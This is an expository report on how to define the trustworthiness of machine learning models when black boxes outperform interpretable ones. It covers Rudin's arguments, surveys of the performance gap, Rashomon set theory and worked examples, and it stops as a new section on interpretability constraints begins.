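# Defining Trustworthiness When Black-Box Models Clearly Outperform Interpretable Ones

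## The question and its terms

Machine learning means fitting a model to past examples so that it can predict new ones. Hospitals use such models to estimate a patient's risk of dying, lenders to estimate the risk of default, and courts in the United States to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Some of these models are short enough to write on an index card, but others contain millions of numbers, and nobody can follow how they get from a patient's record to a prediction. One influential view is that people should not rely on a model they cannot follow, at least for serious decisions, if a model they can follow predicts about as well.

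There may be no such model. Sean Steinle of the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government, raised this difficulty in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (June 2025), writing that it is "unclear how trustworthiness should be formulated" when black-box models significantly outperform interpretable ones. The remark is an objection to a rival view in a paper about something else, and Steinle went on to propose a composite score. The objection makes sense only because Steinle distinguishes performance, which is a model's competence at a narrow task, from trustworthiness, which is its value all things considered. If they were the same, the better predictor would be the more trustworthy model by definition.

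### Black boxes, interpretable models and explanations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses "black box" for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret, but its documentation suggests that people could follow the formula if the company published it. Publishing a model that is too complicated to follow would not make it less complicated. Steinle's question is about complexity, so in this report "black box" on its own means a model that is too complicated to follow.

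An interpretable model is one whose designers have restricted its form so that a person can follow how it reaches each prediction. Rudin gives an example built from court data in Broward County, Florida. The whole model is a rule that predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors, and otherwise predicts no arrest. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs and has similar error rates on the same county's data. Another common form is the scorecard, which gives points for a handful of features and adds them up.

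The meaning of "interpretable" varies by field, and the label can mislead. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* proposes a strict test of whether a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. By that test, a linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep decision tree may be less interpretable than a compact neural network.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's prediction that a separate method produces afterwards. It may not match what the model computed. Rudin argues that it cannot match perfectly, since an explanation that reproduced the black box exactly would make the black box redundant. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs can be wrong about how the model works. For example, a risk model might use only age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An explanation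 method could then conclude that the model predicts arrest because the defendant is Black. This rule would match the model's outputs fairly well, even though the model does not use race.

### Performance

Performance is how well a model does its task on data outside its training set, as measured by a stated score. The simplest score is the error rate. Another is AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends on which cases the testers include. Suppose a model orders 70% of difficult pairs correctly and all of the easy ones. If half the pairs are easy, its AUC is 0.85, and adding more easy cases raises the figure without improving the model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites an example from fertility treatment in which "obvious" cases had inflated a reported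 AUC.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% should turn out to have the condition. Calibration is separate from ranking, which AUC measures. If every risk that a well-calibrated model predicts were halved, its AUC would stay the same even though every predicted risk would be wrong.

All these scores come from a particular dataset, and distribution shift is any difference between that dataset and the data the model receives in use. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine, not anything about the patient's body. Such a model can score well on test images from the same hospitals and then lose accuracy when a hospital changes its equipment.

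### Trust and trustworthiness

According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), philosophers and psychologists agree that trust is an attitude of the person who relies on something, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the thing itself. Both are relative to a task. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) points out that people may trust an untrustworthy system or fail to trust a trustworthy one. A survey of users' confidence is therefore weak evidence of a model's trustworthiness.

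*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and colleagues, 2020) defines trustworthiness relative to a contract, which states a task, a kind of data and a standard of success. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that tampering with the model's ability to keep the contract could change the person's trust. A nurse who would rely on a screening tool just as much if it were broken has unwarranted trust, even when the tool works.

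That definition does not require anyone to understand the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. Advocates of interpretable models do not claim that such models automatically deserve trust. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". For example, a doctor who can read a model may find good reasons to reject it.

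### The interpretability-first rule

The rule is to choose the most interpretable model among those whose performance is close to the best. Steinle attributes it to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. That paper supplies the idea of the Rashomon set, a set of near-best models, but it is mainly about how heavily various good models depend on a given variable. The recommendation is clearer in Rudin, who tentatively proposes a legal mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box when an interpretable model with the same performance exists.

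*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes how to apply the idea to data in rows and columns. The analyst first trains black boxes to find out what performance is achievable, then tries to match it with modern interpretable methods. On a loan-default dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, boosted trees (a black box that combines many decision trees) reached 72.3% accuracy and an eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%. An interpretable model that combines several small scores reached 73.8%, so following the rule loses no accuracy on this dataset.

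An example with invented numbers shows where it stops working. A hospital wants to predict which patients will need intensive care. Its best black box misclassifies 10% of test patients, and its best scorecard misclassifies 11%. The hospital decided in advance that a difference of up to two percentage points is close enough. The scorecard is within that margin, so the hospital uses it and accepts 100 extra errors per 10,000 patients in return for a model its doctors can check.

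If the scorecard is instead wrong about 20% of patients, no interpretable model is within two points of the best, and the rule can only select among black boxes. The hospital can use a black box, widen the margin until the scorecard qualifies, or deploy neither. Each choice depends on an assumption that isn't part of the rule.

If the hospital uses the black box, it assumes that the 10% will hold in its own wards. In slides for the Philadelphia Fed, Rudin listed assumptions people make when they rely on a black box, including that staff enter the inputs correctly, that the dataset is sound and that the reported accuracy represents the population of interest. If staff typed 130 inputs by hand with a 1% chance of a mistake in each, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake.

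Widening the margin to ten points means accepting 1,000 extra errors per 10,000 patients. That could be reasonable if doctors who can read the scorecard would catch at least half of its 2,000 errors without overruling it where it is right, but whether they do so needs to be tested by experiment. Otherwise the hospital is accepting extra errors solely to have a model it can understand, and has to decide how many it will accept. Rudin gives a formula for this kind of trade-off in models made of logical conditions: minimise the share of training cases that the model gets wrong, plus λ times the model's size. With λ at 0.01, the analyst would give up one percentage point of training accuracy to make the model one term shorter. If one model has 5 terms and 20% error and another has 55 terms and 10% error, the formula favours the shorter one only if λ, which the hospital has to choose, is above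 0.002.

Deploying neither model assumes that current practice is better, or at least safer. If doctors working unaided are wrong about 25% of patients, deploying neither means 1,500 more errors per 10,000 patients than using the black box, and 500 more than using the scorecard that the hospital thought too inaccurate. Refusing both makes more sense as a delay, in the hope that a better scorecard can still be found. Rudin would probably think the delay worthwhile. She reported in 2018 that she had not yet met a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. She also noted that interpretable models take considerable effort and that many organisations lack analysts who can build them, so the scorecard's 20% error rate may reflect the analyst's work more than the difficulty of the problem.

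Rudin and colleagues allow exceptions in their 2024 paper, including cases where "there is no practical way to create an interpretable model". This partly answers Steinle's objection. But an exception only permits the hospital to use a black box, and gives it no way to tell which black boxes deserve reliance.

### The surgeon example

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, posted the best-known illustration of the dilemma on Twitter on 20 February 2020. A cancer patient must choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. Hinton asked whether the reader would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. *Machine Learning Interpretability* (Woods, 2022), an article for the Vector Institute, where Hinton was chief scientific adviser, reported that there was no consensus on the right answer, or even on how to approach the question.

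In this example, the less successful option is a person, whose brain is also hard to inspect, and no interpretable machine is available. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues wrote that the choice would be moot once someone built an interpretable robotic surgeon, and argued from results in computer vision that such a machine should be just as good. That forecast doesn't help a patient who has to choose before such a machine exists.

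Hinton also takes the cure rates as given, but a real patient would need a source for them. The essay *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* observes that the human figure is an average over many surgical teams, some of which may do better than 90%, and that surgeons can improve their statistics by taking easy cases. Someone should check whether the AI's 90% comes from easy cases too.

An overall cure rate can hide large differences between patients. Kate Crawford, an AI researcher, replied to Hinton by asking about the other 10%: what if the training data over-represented white men, and the machine did consistently worse for women and Black people? In an invented example, 80% of tumours are typical, and the AI cures 98% of those but only 58% of the rest, which gives it an overall rate of 90%. If the human surgeon cures 80% of both kinds, a patient with an unusual tumour is much better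 off with the human, and a hospital that sent each patient to the better surgeon would cure about 94%. The essay concedes that the AI surgeon is the better choice for someone who knows only the two overall rates.

The example ends with the operation, so it omits what happens after an error. *Explainability matters* (2025) considers a medical system that gives its conclusions without reasons. The doctor can judge its advice only against their own assessment of the patient. If the advice proves wrong, the manufacturer could share liability with the doctor or bear all of it. A cure rate does not establish who is accountable to the patient for an error, or whether the same fault will harm the next patient.

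Some replies to Hinton held that medicine has long dealt with the same problems. *All Boxes Are Black* (2020) quotes Peter Wang, chief executive of the software company Anaconda, who said that anyone who takes a pill is already weighing the chance of a cure against the chance of complications. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts the comparison for medical outcomes, but adds that patients also want answers to questions about their treatment, which an opaque system cannot give. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) says the analogy "seems misguided" because medicine already requires different levels of understanding for different tools; only specialists, for example, may operate a radiography machine. It favors deciding case by case whether to give up performance for explainability. The drug comparison shows that not knowing how something works does not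 always rule out using it, but leaves open what must take the place of that knowledge.

### How large a gap is substantial

Steinle wrote "significantly" without giving a number, and no single number would suit every use. Ten percentage points of extra error may be tolerable in choosing advertisements but not in intensive care. In an interview with AIhub, Rudin said that black boxes are generally fine where people do not much care if things go wrong, or where a human can correct or verify the output afterwards.

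The choice of score also affects the size of the gap and largely determines whether there is one. Suppose two models screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer. The black box misses 10 cancers and raises 990 false alarms, for an error rate of 10%. The scorecard misses 50 and raises 1,050 false alarms, for an error rate of 11%. The difference in error rate is within a two-point margin, but the scorecard misses five times as many cancers.

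The answer to Steinle's question depends first on whether the performance gap is real. A real gap would persist after a serious attempt to build a good interpretable model, with both models tested on data like those they will meet in use and scored in a way that reflects the actual harm of their errors. The answer also depends on what interpretability was meant to provide. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* traces the demand for it to a mismatch between test scores and real-world consequences, and cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was presumably genuine, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first could have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. A person who can read the model has a chance of noticing this problem.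 The remaining question is whether other evidence, such as trials, monitoring or a long operating record, can give the same protection when nobody can read the model.

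## What surveys of interpretable AI say about the performance gap

Steinle's objection assumes that black boxes sometimes predict much better than any interpretable model, and cites a survey of the field as support. In that survey, *Interpreting Black-Box Models*, Hassija, Chamola and colleagues (2023) described methods for making AI systems easier to understand and asserted a trade-off between performance and interpretability. It is a narrative survey, in which reviewers choose papers and describe them in prose. They wrote that they chose papers for their content and impact, with a preference for recent work. Such a survey can show which methods exist and what researchers believe, but it cannot show how often black boxes perform better, or by how much, unless it reports measurements from a fair sample of studies.

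### Plots of accuracy against interpretability

Hassija and colleagues write that models with a simple structure are easier to explain, but that "accuracy suffers as a result of this intrinsic interpretability". They cite two works in support, a 2001 essay by the statistician Leo Breiman and a 2016 paper on machine learning for safer gambling. The gambling paper concerns a single application. Rudin and colleagues cite Breiman's essay in support of the opposing view, for the idea that many problems have a large Rashomon set of near-best models, one of which may well be interpretable.

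The survey also includes a plot that ranks widely used algorithms by accuracy and interpretability. The caption and surrounding text give no dataset, score or source for the ranking, and according to the article's data statement, the reviewers generated and analysed no datasets, so the plot illustrates an opinion. The survey does give an accuracy of about 70% for an interpretable version of a model that predicts who will benefit from an antidepressant, but no figure for the original model, so the gap can't be calculated from this example either.

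DARPA, the US military's research agency, had already printed a similar, well-known plot in its call for proposals for the Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme. Rudin reproduced it in 2018 with the label "fictional", because it had no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also asked which algorithms a plot of real results would compare. It would be unfair, for example, to compare CART, a 1984 method for building decision trees, with a deep network from 2018. On a classic test problem that Rudin and colleagues reproduce, CART built a tree with 16 end points and 69% test accuracy, while a newer algorithm found one with nine end points and 73% accuracy. Using CART to represent decision trees on that problem would therefore make interpretable models look worse than they are.

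This criticism removes a piece of evidence for the trade-off, but it does not show that there is no trade-off, since a sketch drawn without data could still be right.

### The case against a general trade-off

In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues argued that science has not shown interpretable models to be less accurate in general, if the comparison covers the whole process of turning data into knowledge. In that process, analysts train a model, look at the results, correct the data and train again. They can do this better if they understand the model.

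The main example comes from Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and accounting records of cables dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose, and correcting these improved performance significantly. In the end, the most accurate models were simple. This is a good reason to doubt comparisons on fixed datasets, but one project cannot show how often the same thing happens elsewhere. Rudin and colleagues accept that analysts might make such corrections without understanding the model, but expect this to be much harder.

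They also defend their claim for fixed datasets, with a different argument for each type of data. In tabular data, each column means something by itself, such as age or number of past strokes, and they report that most algorithms predict about equally well. In images, sound and text, a single pixel or word means little by itself, and they agree that neural networks have the advantage. For these data, they propose building interpretable neural networks. One kind compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and displays the comparisons.

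That answer relies on a looser meaning of "interpretable". A doctor could see which earlier scan the network had matched with a new one, but could not work through the calculation behind the match. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully from partially interpretable models, and prefer fully interpretable ones for most tabular problems. Someone who insists on full interpretability for images may still face a large performance gap. Rudin and colleagues also concede that there is "almost always" a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models. A hospital that wants a model its doctors can memorise should therefore expect to lose some accuracy, even if a longer interpretable model would lose none.

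The two surveys disagree less than they seem to, because they count different models as interpretable. When Hassija and colleagues say that interpretability reduces accuracy, they are referring to linear models, decision trees, rules and similar methods. Rudin and colleagues also include networks that Hassija and colleagues would probably call black boxes.

### How the claim spreads

Rudin wrote in 2018 that, to her knowledge, every recent review implied that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability generally occurs. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the reviews rely on the same experiments. Suppose one team finds that a black box performs better on a single dataset and writes that interpretability "may" reduce accuracy. A first survey cites this result but drops the "may". If a second survey then cites both the team and the first survey, its readers see two references for a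 single experiment.

Some published papers repeat claims about the trade-off from earlier papers. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) describes a healthcare paper that repeats an earlier statement that "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility", so its readers get the claim third-hand, although it also presents work that denies the claim. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, is more careful. It warns that complicated models are not necessarily more accurate, and says the trade-off appears when the true pattern is complex and the data are varied and plentiful enough to reveal it. These conditions are plausible, but they also come from an earlier paper, and the passage gives no measurements of how often they hold.

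Surveys of explanation methods may be especially prone to overstate the performance gap. Rudin and colleagues suggest this is because many of these methods train a simple model to imitate a black box, and an imitation usually loses something. This loss is not the performance gap. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a model's accuracy, which is how often it matches the truth, from its fidelity, which is how often it matches the black box. If a black box answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy and a simple model agrees with it 90% of the time, the simple model's accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on whether the two disagree where the black box is right or where it is wrong. An analyst can also train an interpretable model directly on the true outcomes, without imitating a black box.

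Some reviews repeat the claim that less interpretable models tend to be more accurate, alongside results that do not support it. *Predictive Value of Machine Learning in Knee Osteoarthritis Progression* cites another work for this claim, then reports that its own data, from a limited number of studies, did not verify the advantage of deep learning. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a review of models for stroke patients, found a mean AUC of 0.83 for regression models and 0.81 for machine-learning models. It still called machine learning "generally superior or equivalent", citing individual studies in which machine learning was slightly ahead.

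Claims that evidence is missing can also be out of date. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) says there has been "no formal study of the statistical cost of interpretability", but *Enforcing Interpretability* had analyzed that cost mathematically five years earlier. The 2025 review does describe two sets of measurements. In one, on 16 classification tasks from drug research, black boxes that combined many models were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists, but only by a limited margin. The other, on real policy problems, showed no direct trade-off between accuracy and how well people could explain the models.

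### Reviews that pool measurements

A systematic review is better suited to the question because the reviewers state how they searched and which studies they would accept, then extract the same figures from each study. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou, Jie and colleagues (2019) compared machine learning with logistic regression, a standard interpretable method, for predicting medical outcomes. They included 71 of the 927 studies they found, and concluded that machine learning performed no better than logistic regression. Rudin and colleagues cite this review for their claim about tabular data.

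That review's comparison is not quite the one Steinle needs. Its most common machine-learning method, used in 30 studies, was the classification tree, which is usually interpretable. The datasets were also small, with a median sample of 1,250 and a median of eight cases of the predicted outcome for each input variable, which gives complex models little chance to show an advantage.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison between an interpretable method and a black box. Neural networks tended to perform better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, although their lead narrowed over time. Generalized additive models remained competitive on smaller datasets, and the reviewers judged the trade-off modest for many tabular problems. Many of the underlying studies omitted details of the data or the network's complexity,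 so it is hard to tell whether a network that performed worse was a good one.

Smaller medical reviews give mixed results. For leaks after stomach-cancer surgery, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* reports a pooled AUC of 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression. That would be a substantial gap, but it comes from two machine-learning models and four regression models, and the reviewers call it exploratory. For spasticity, a disorder of muscle control, *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity* reports accuracies of 74–96% for interpretable models and 87–95% for black boxes. Few of those studies compared the two kinds of model directly, so the difference could arise because one kind was tested on easier patients.

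The largest claim for a consistent gap concerns medical images. *Beyond Post hoc Explanations* (Singh, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies that tested interpretable and black-box models on the same patients. On average, the interpretable models' AUC was lower by 0.063 in radiology, 0.058 in pathology and 0.071 in ophthalmology. A difference of 0.063 means the black box correctly ranks about six more of every 100 pairs of patients. The reviewers suggest the gap may be "a fundamental architectural limit".

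The review is weak evidence that Rudin and colleagues are wrong about images. Its reference list does not identify the 31 studies, so readers cannot check which models it counted as interpretable. Elsewhere, it gives logistic regression, decision trees and generalized additive models as examples. Guidotti and colleagues had noted that standard interpretable models cannot work directly on images. If the 31 studies used such models, a performance gap would be expected, and the result does not test the interpretable networks that Rudin and colleagues recommend. The review also contradicts itself on the fidelity of LIME, a popular explanation method, which it scores first at 0.81 and later at 30–40%.

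*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes systematic evaluations of interpretable models as scarce, even for tabular data. It responds with a large benchmark, which is a more direct way to measure the performance gap than a survey.

### What the surveys advise when the gap is real

| Survey | Claim about the gap | Evidence | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and colleagues | Interpretability sometimes costs accuracy | Examples from other papers | Accept any black box if errors have no consequences |
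| Rudin and colleagues | No general trade-off | Own projects and cited experiments | Use interpretable models for high stakes "if possible" |
| *Explainable AI (XAI)* | Appears under certain conditions | Citations | Discuss the trade-off with users |
| Hassija and colleagues | Interpretability reduces accuracy | Two citations and a plot without data | Explain the black box |
| *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* | Often modest for tabular data | Systematic review | Interpretability may favour additive models |
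| Singh and colleagues | AUC lower by about 0.06–0.07 for medical images | 31 pooled studies, not identified | Require interpretable models for the highest risks |

Most of the methods Hassija and colleagues review explain a black box after training, so a hospital that follows their advice still relies on the black box, even though they wrote that "the black box is not an option anymore". In comparing the methods, they warn that people can easily manipulate LIME to hide a model's biases. For language models, they recommend explanation methods and offer no interpretable alternative. They also propose training a language model to explain other black boxes, but caution that the quality of its explanations would depend on its training data. A hospital that used this second model would need a reason to trust it too.

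Rudin and colleagues qualify their advice with "if possible" and don't say what to do when following it is not possible. They do say that good performance would not be enough in every case. In their view, even a very reliable self-driving car would cause problems if its vision system failed, the car crashed and nobody could find the reason. This argument concerns what people need after an error, and it applies however large the performance gap is.

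Only Singh and colleagues both quantify the gap and say what to do about it. They would require interpretable models for life-threatening decisions, such as predicting deaths in intensive care. For treatment planning, they would allow complex models if developers document them fully and clinical experts check the explanations. For screening support, such as reading routine mammograms, they would accept black boxes with standard explanations. This plan requires the most interpretability where mistakes are most serious, but the reviewers acknowledge that small losses of performance could have significant clinical consequences. The level of risk cannot by itself decide between an interpretable model and a more accurate black box, because higher stakes make both accuracy and the ability to check a model more important.

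## Mathematical results on when an accurate interpretable model exists

Surveys leave it unclear how often black boxes predict much better than interpretable models. Mathematical results instead give conditions under which an accurate interpretable model must exist, even if nobody has found it yet. These results are relevant to Steinle's problem only if real datasets meet the conditions.

### The Rashomon set

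Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and let L(f) be the loss of a model f, a number that rises as its predictions get worse. If f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

The Rashomon set is every model in a class F whose loss is within ε of the lowest loss in F. If the best model misclassifies 20% of patients and ε is two percentage points, the set contains every model in F that misclassifies at most 22%. The analyst chooses F, the loss and ε. To compare interpretable models with black boxes, F has to include both.

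In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) says accuracy and interpretability conflict when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. The interpretability-first rule has no model to select in exactly these cases.

### Why a large Rashomon set contains simple models

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) proves that a large Rashomon set must contain simple models if certain assumptions hold. The proof starts with a complex class of models and a simpler class inside it, such as all linear models and the subset that are scorecards with a few whole-number coefficients.

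The theorem's most important assumption is that every model in the complex class's Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance δ of it, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. The theorem also assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that the losses of two models a distance d apart differ by at most K × d, for some fixed K. A count of errors is not smooth in this sense, because a tiny change in a patient's score can move it across the threshold and flip the prediction, so the theorem is better suited to losses based on predicted probabilities.

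In the argument, each model is a point in space, and the Rashomon set is filled with as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as fit inside it. Each ball contains a simple model, because the model at its centre has one within δ. Each ball lies inside the Rashomon set, so that simple model's loss is within ε of the best. The balls do not overlap, so these simple models are all different. If 40 balls fit, there are at least 40 accurate simple models, and a larger Rashomon set has room for more.

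Whether an accurate simple model exists depends mainly on how closely simple models can approximate the good complex ones. The best complex model, f*, also has a simple model within distance δ of it, and by smoothness that simple model's loss is at most L(f*) + Kδ, however small the Rashomon set is. With K = 1 and δ = 0.01, some simple model comes within 0.01 of the best possible loss. A large Rashomon set means there are many such models, which makes it easier to find one and leaves room to choose among them.

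Approximation theory guarantees that accurate models of some interpretable types exist, but they may have to be enormous. Semenova and colleagues list one such result for models that divide the inputs into cells and make one prediction per cell, as a decision tree does. For a fixed division into N cells, with d inputs, the bound on the error is proportional to N^(−1/d). With one input, ten times as many cells cut the bound to a tenth. With ten inputs, the same cut takes ten billion times as many cells, which would make a tree too large for anyone to read. This is a worst case, and most real patterns are probably much easier to approximate.

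Rudin and colleagues argued in 2024 that closeness generally holds for tabular data. They noted that shallow trees can approximate deeper ones and that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to a single, deeper tree. The equivalence does not help a doctor if the single tree is too deep to follow. Their stronger evidence comes from the FICO loan data, where an algorithm found a tree with seven leaves, or end points, in 8.1 seconds. The tree was about 72% accurate, level with the black boxes described earlier.

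A related theorem does not assume closeness or smoothness, only that at least one simple model belongs to the Rashomon set when loss is measured on the whole population, which nobody can check. To show how likely this is, Semenova and colleagues treat the simple class as a random sample from the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a random sample of 526 from the 100,000 is enough for the guarantee to hold with at least 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156. Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. Interpretable models are not a random sample, because they share the same restrictions and may therefore all miss the same pattern.

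### The rule of thumb

Analysts can rarely measure a Rashomon set directly, so Semenova and colleagues offer a rule of thumb: if many different algorithms perform similarly, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a simple accurate model probably exists. The algorithms must produce different models, which analysts can check by counting how often the models' predictions disagree.

They tested the idea on 38 public datasets with five algorithms: logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. To estimate the size of each Rashomon set, they sampled 250,000 decision trees for each split of the data and calculated the fraction of all such trees that came within five percentage points of the best result. Even a "large" set contained only about one in 10^39 of the possible trees.

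Wherever the Rashomon set was large, the five algorithms scored within about five points of each other. But they sometimes also scored alike when the measured set was small, so the rule of thumb that similar scores indicate a large set has exceptions. Semenova and colleagues suggest that the measurement may be wrong in these cases, since correlated inputs can make a set look smaller than it is.

Logistic regression and CART usually produce interpretable models. If they score as well as the other three, the analyst has an accurate interpretable model and doesn't need a theorem to show that one exists. The rule is more useful to someone who has tried only black boxes, or who wants an even smaller model. A spread of five points may also be too wide to count as "alike", since the hospital in the earlier example would accept a difference of only two points.

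When the algorithms score differently, Semenova and colleagues say that their theory offers none of these advantages, and they suggest trying more complex models. Steinle's objection is about these cases.

### From noisy outcomes to simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives noise as a reason to expect large Rashomon sets in practice. Noise here means that the outcome is partly random given the recorded inputs, so two patients with identical records may fare differently. Rudin and colleagues describe in four steps how noise leads to simple models.

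1. Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from sample to sample. In samples of 100 patients, the measured error of a model that is wrong 10% of the time typically varies by about 3 points. For a model that is wrong 30% of the time, it varies by about 4.6.
2. This variation makes it easier for a flexible model to fit accidents in the training data, so it does worse on new data than on the data it learned from.
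3. The analyst notices the problem by training on part of the data and testing on the rest, and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models are close to the best. By the argument about balls, even simpler models should then do about as well.

The direct proof that noise enlarges this fraction covers ridge regression (linear regression that penalises large coefficients) with noise added to the inputs. In predicting illness or reoffending, the noise that matters is in the outcomes. Semenova and colleagues had shown that the size of the Rashomon set for ridge regression does not depend on the outcomes, so noisier outcomes would not enlarge it. The third step also depends on how much data the analyst has. With millions of records, a flexible model may average out the noise, leaving the analyst no reason to simplify.

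Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that whether black boxes outperform interpretable models depends on how noisy the problem is. In a non-noisy problem, the input determines the label. For example, a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. Rudin counts computer vision and language as non-noisy, and agrees that very complex neural networks dominate both. Rudin writes that these networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems, such as predicting reoffending, and that they can't. Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables, are now a test of that claim.

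Rudin's historical example comes from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO). Hoadley found that all the models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on test data. A large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm. They disagree partly about which models count as simple. Rudin thinks Breiman had in mind only linear models and CART.

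Noise cannot be the whole explanation. The MNIST images of handwritten digits have almost no noise, yet nearly any method does well on them because the digits look so different from one another. Rudin and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a complicated function produces labels with no noise and the Rashomon set is tiny. This explains the loss mentioned earlier when a simple model imitates a black box, because the black box's outputs are a complicated function with no noise.

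Some problems fall on both sides of the division. Predicting from a mammogram whether a woman will develop cancer within five years involves a noisy outcome, but the input is an image, and a scorecard of pixels is unlikely to be nearly as accurate as a good neural network. The amount of noise depends on what the hospital records. A new blood test could make an illness more predictable, which might reveal a gap in accuracy between interpretable and black-box models that noise had hidden.

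### A worked example: exclusive-or

An invented example shows how far noise can close the gap. Two drugs each cure a disease but cancel each other out, so a patient recovers only after taking exactly one of them, a pattern called exclusive-or. Half the patients take each drug, independently of the other. Random noise then reverses each outcome with probability η ≤ 0.5. The best possible model predicts recovery for patients who took exactly one drug, and is right with probability 1 − η.

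An additive model gives each drug a score, adds the scores and predicts recovery if the total is above a threshold. To reproduce the pattern, the totals for "first drug only" and "second drug only" would both have to be above the threshold, and the totals for "both" and "neither" would both have to be at or below it. This is impossible, because the first two totals add up to the same number as the last two. The model can get at most three of the four combinations right, for instance by predicting recovery for everyone who took at least one drug. Its accuracy is then 0.75 × (1 − η) + 0.25 × η = 0.75 − 0.5η.

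| Noise (η) | Best model | Best additive model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The gap shrinks steadily as noise increases, but it closes only when the outcome is a coin toss and no model can predict it better than chance. Even at η = 0.3, which is a lot of noise, a hospital using the additive model would make 1,000 more errors per 10,000 patients than one using the best model. The closeness assumption fails here because every additive model disagrees with the best model on at least a quarter of patients.

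A decision tree with four leaves matches the best model at every level of noise. It splits on whether the patient took the first drug, then on whether they took the second. A generalized additive model with one extra term for the pair of drugs does equally well. The performance gap on the noiseless data is therefore either 25 points or zero, depending on which models the hospital counts as interpretable.

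An analyst could still miss the tree. Neither drug predicts recovery by itself, since the recovery rate is 50% with or without it. CART chooses each split for its immediate benefit, and splitting on either drug first has none.

Small trees also fail on larger versions of the pattern. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no inputs and the label depends on whether the number of yeses is odd. An exact tree needs 1,024 leaves, and a tree with 32 leaves cannot exceed 52% accuracy even without noise. Yet anyone can apply this rule by counting the yeses.

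Noise favours simple models more when data are scarce. With η = 0.3 and only three patients for each combination of drugs, an analyst who predicts the majority outcome will choose the wrong prediction for a given combination about 22% of the time. A model that learns each combination separately would then average about 61% accuracy, barely above the additive model's limit of 60%, although an additive model trained on the same 12 patients would also fall short of its limit. With 2,500 patients per combination, the majority would almost never be wrong, and the ten-point gap between the two models would return.

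### Interpretability as a constraint on learning

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Shai Ben-David and Daniel Roy analysed this effect of sample size in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They asked what happens when the analyst may choose only from interpretable models. They left interpretability undefined and assumed only that somebody has judged each model interpretable or not before seeing the training data.

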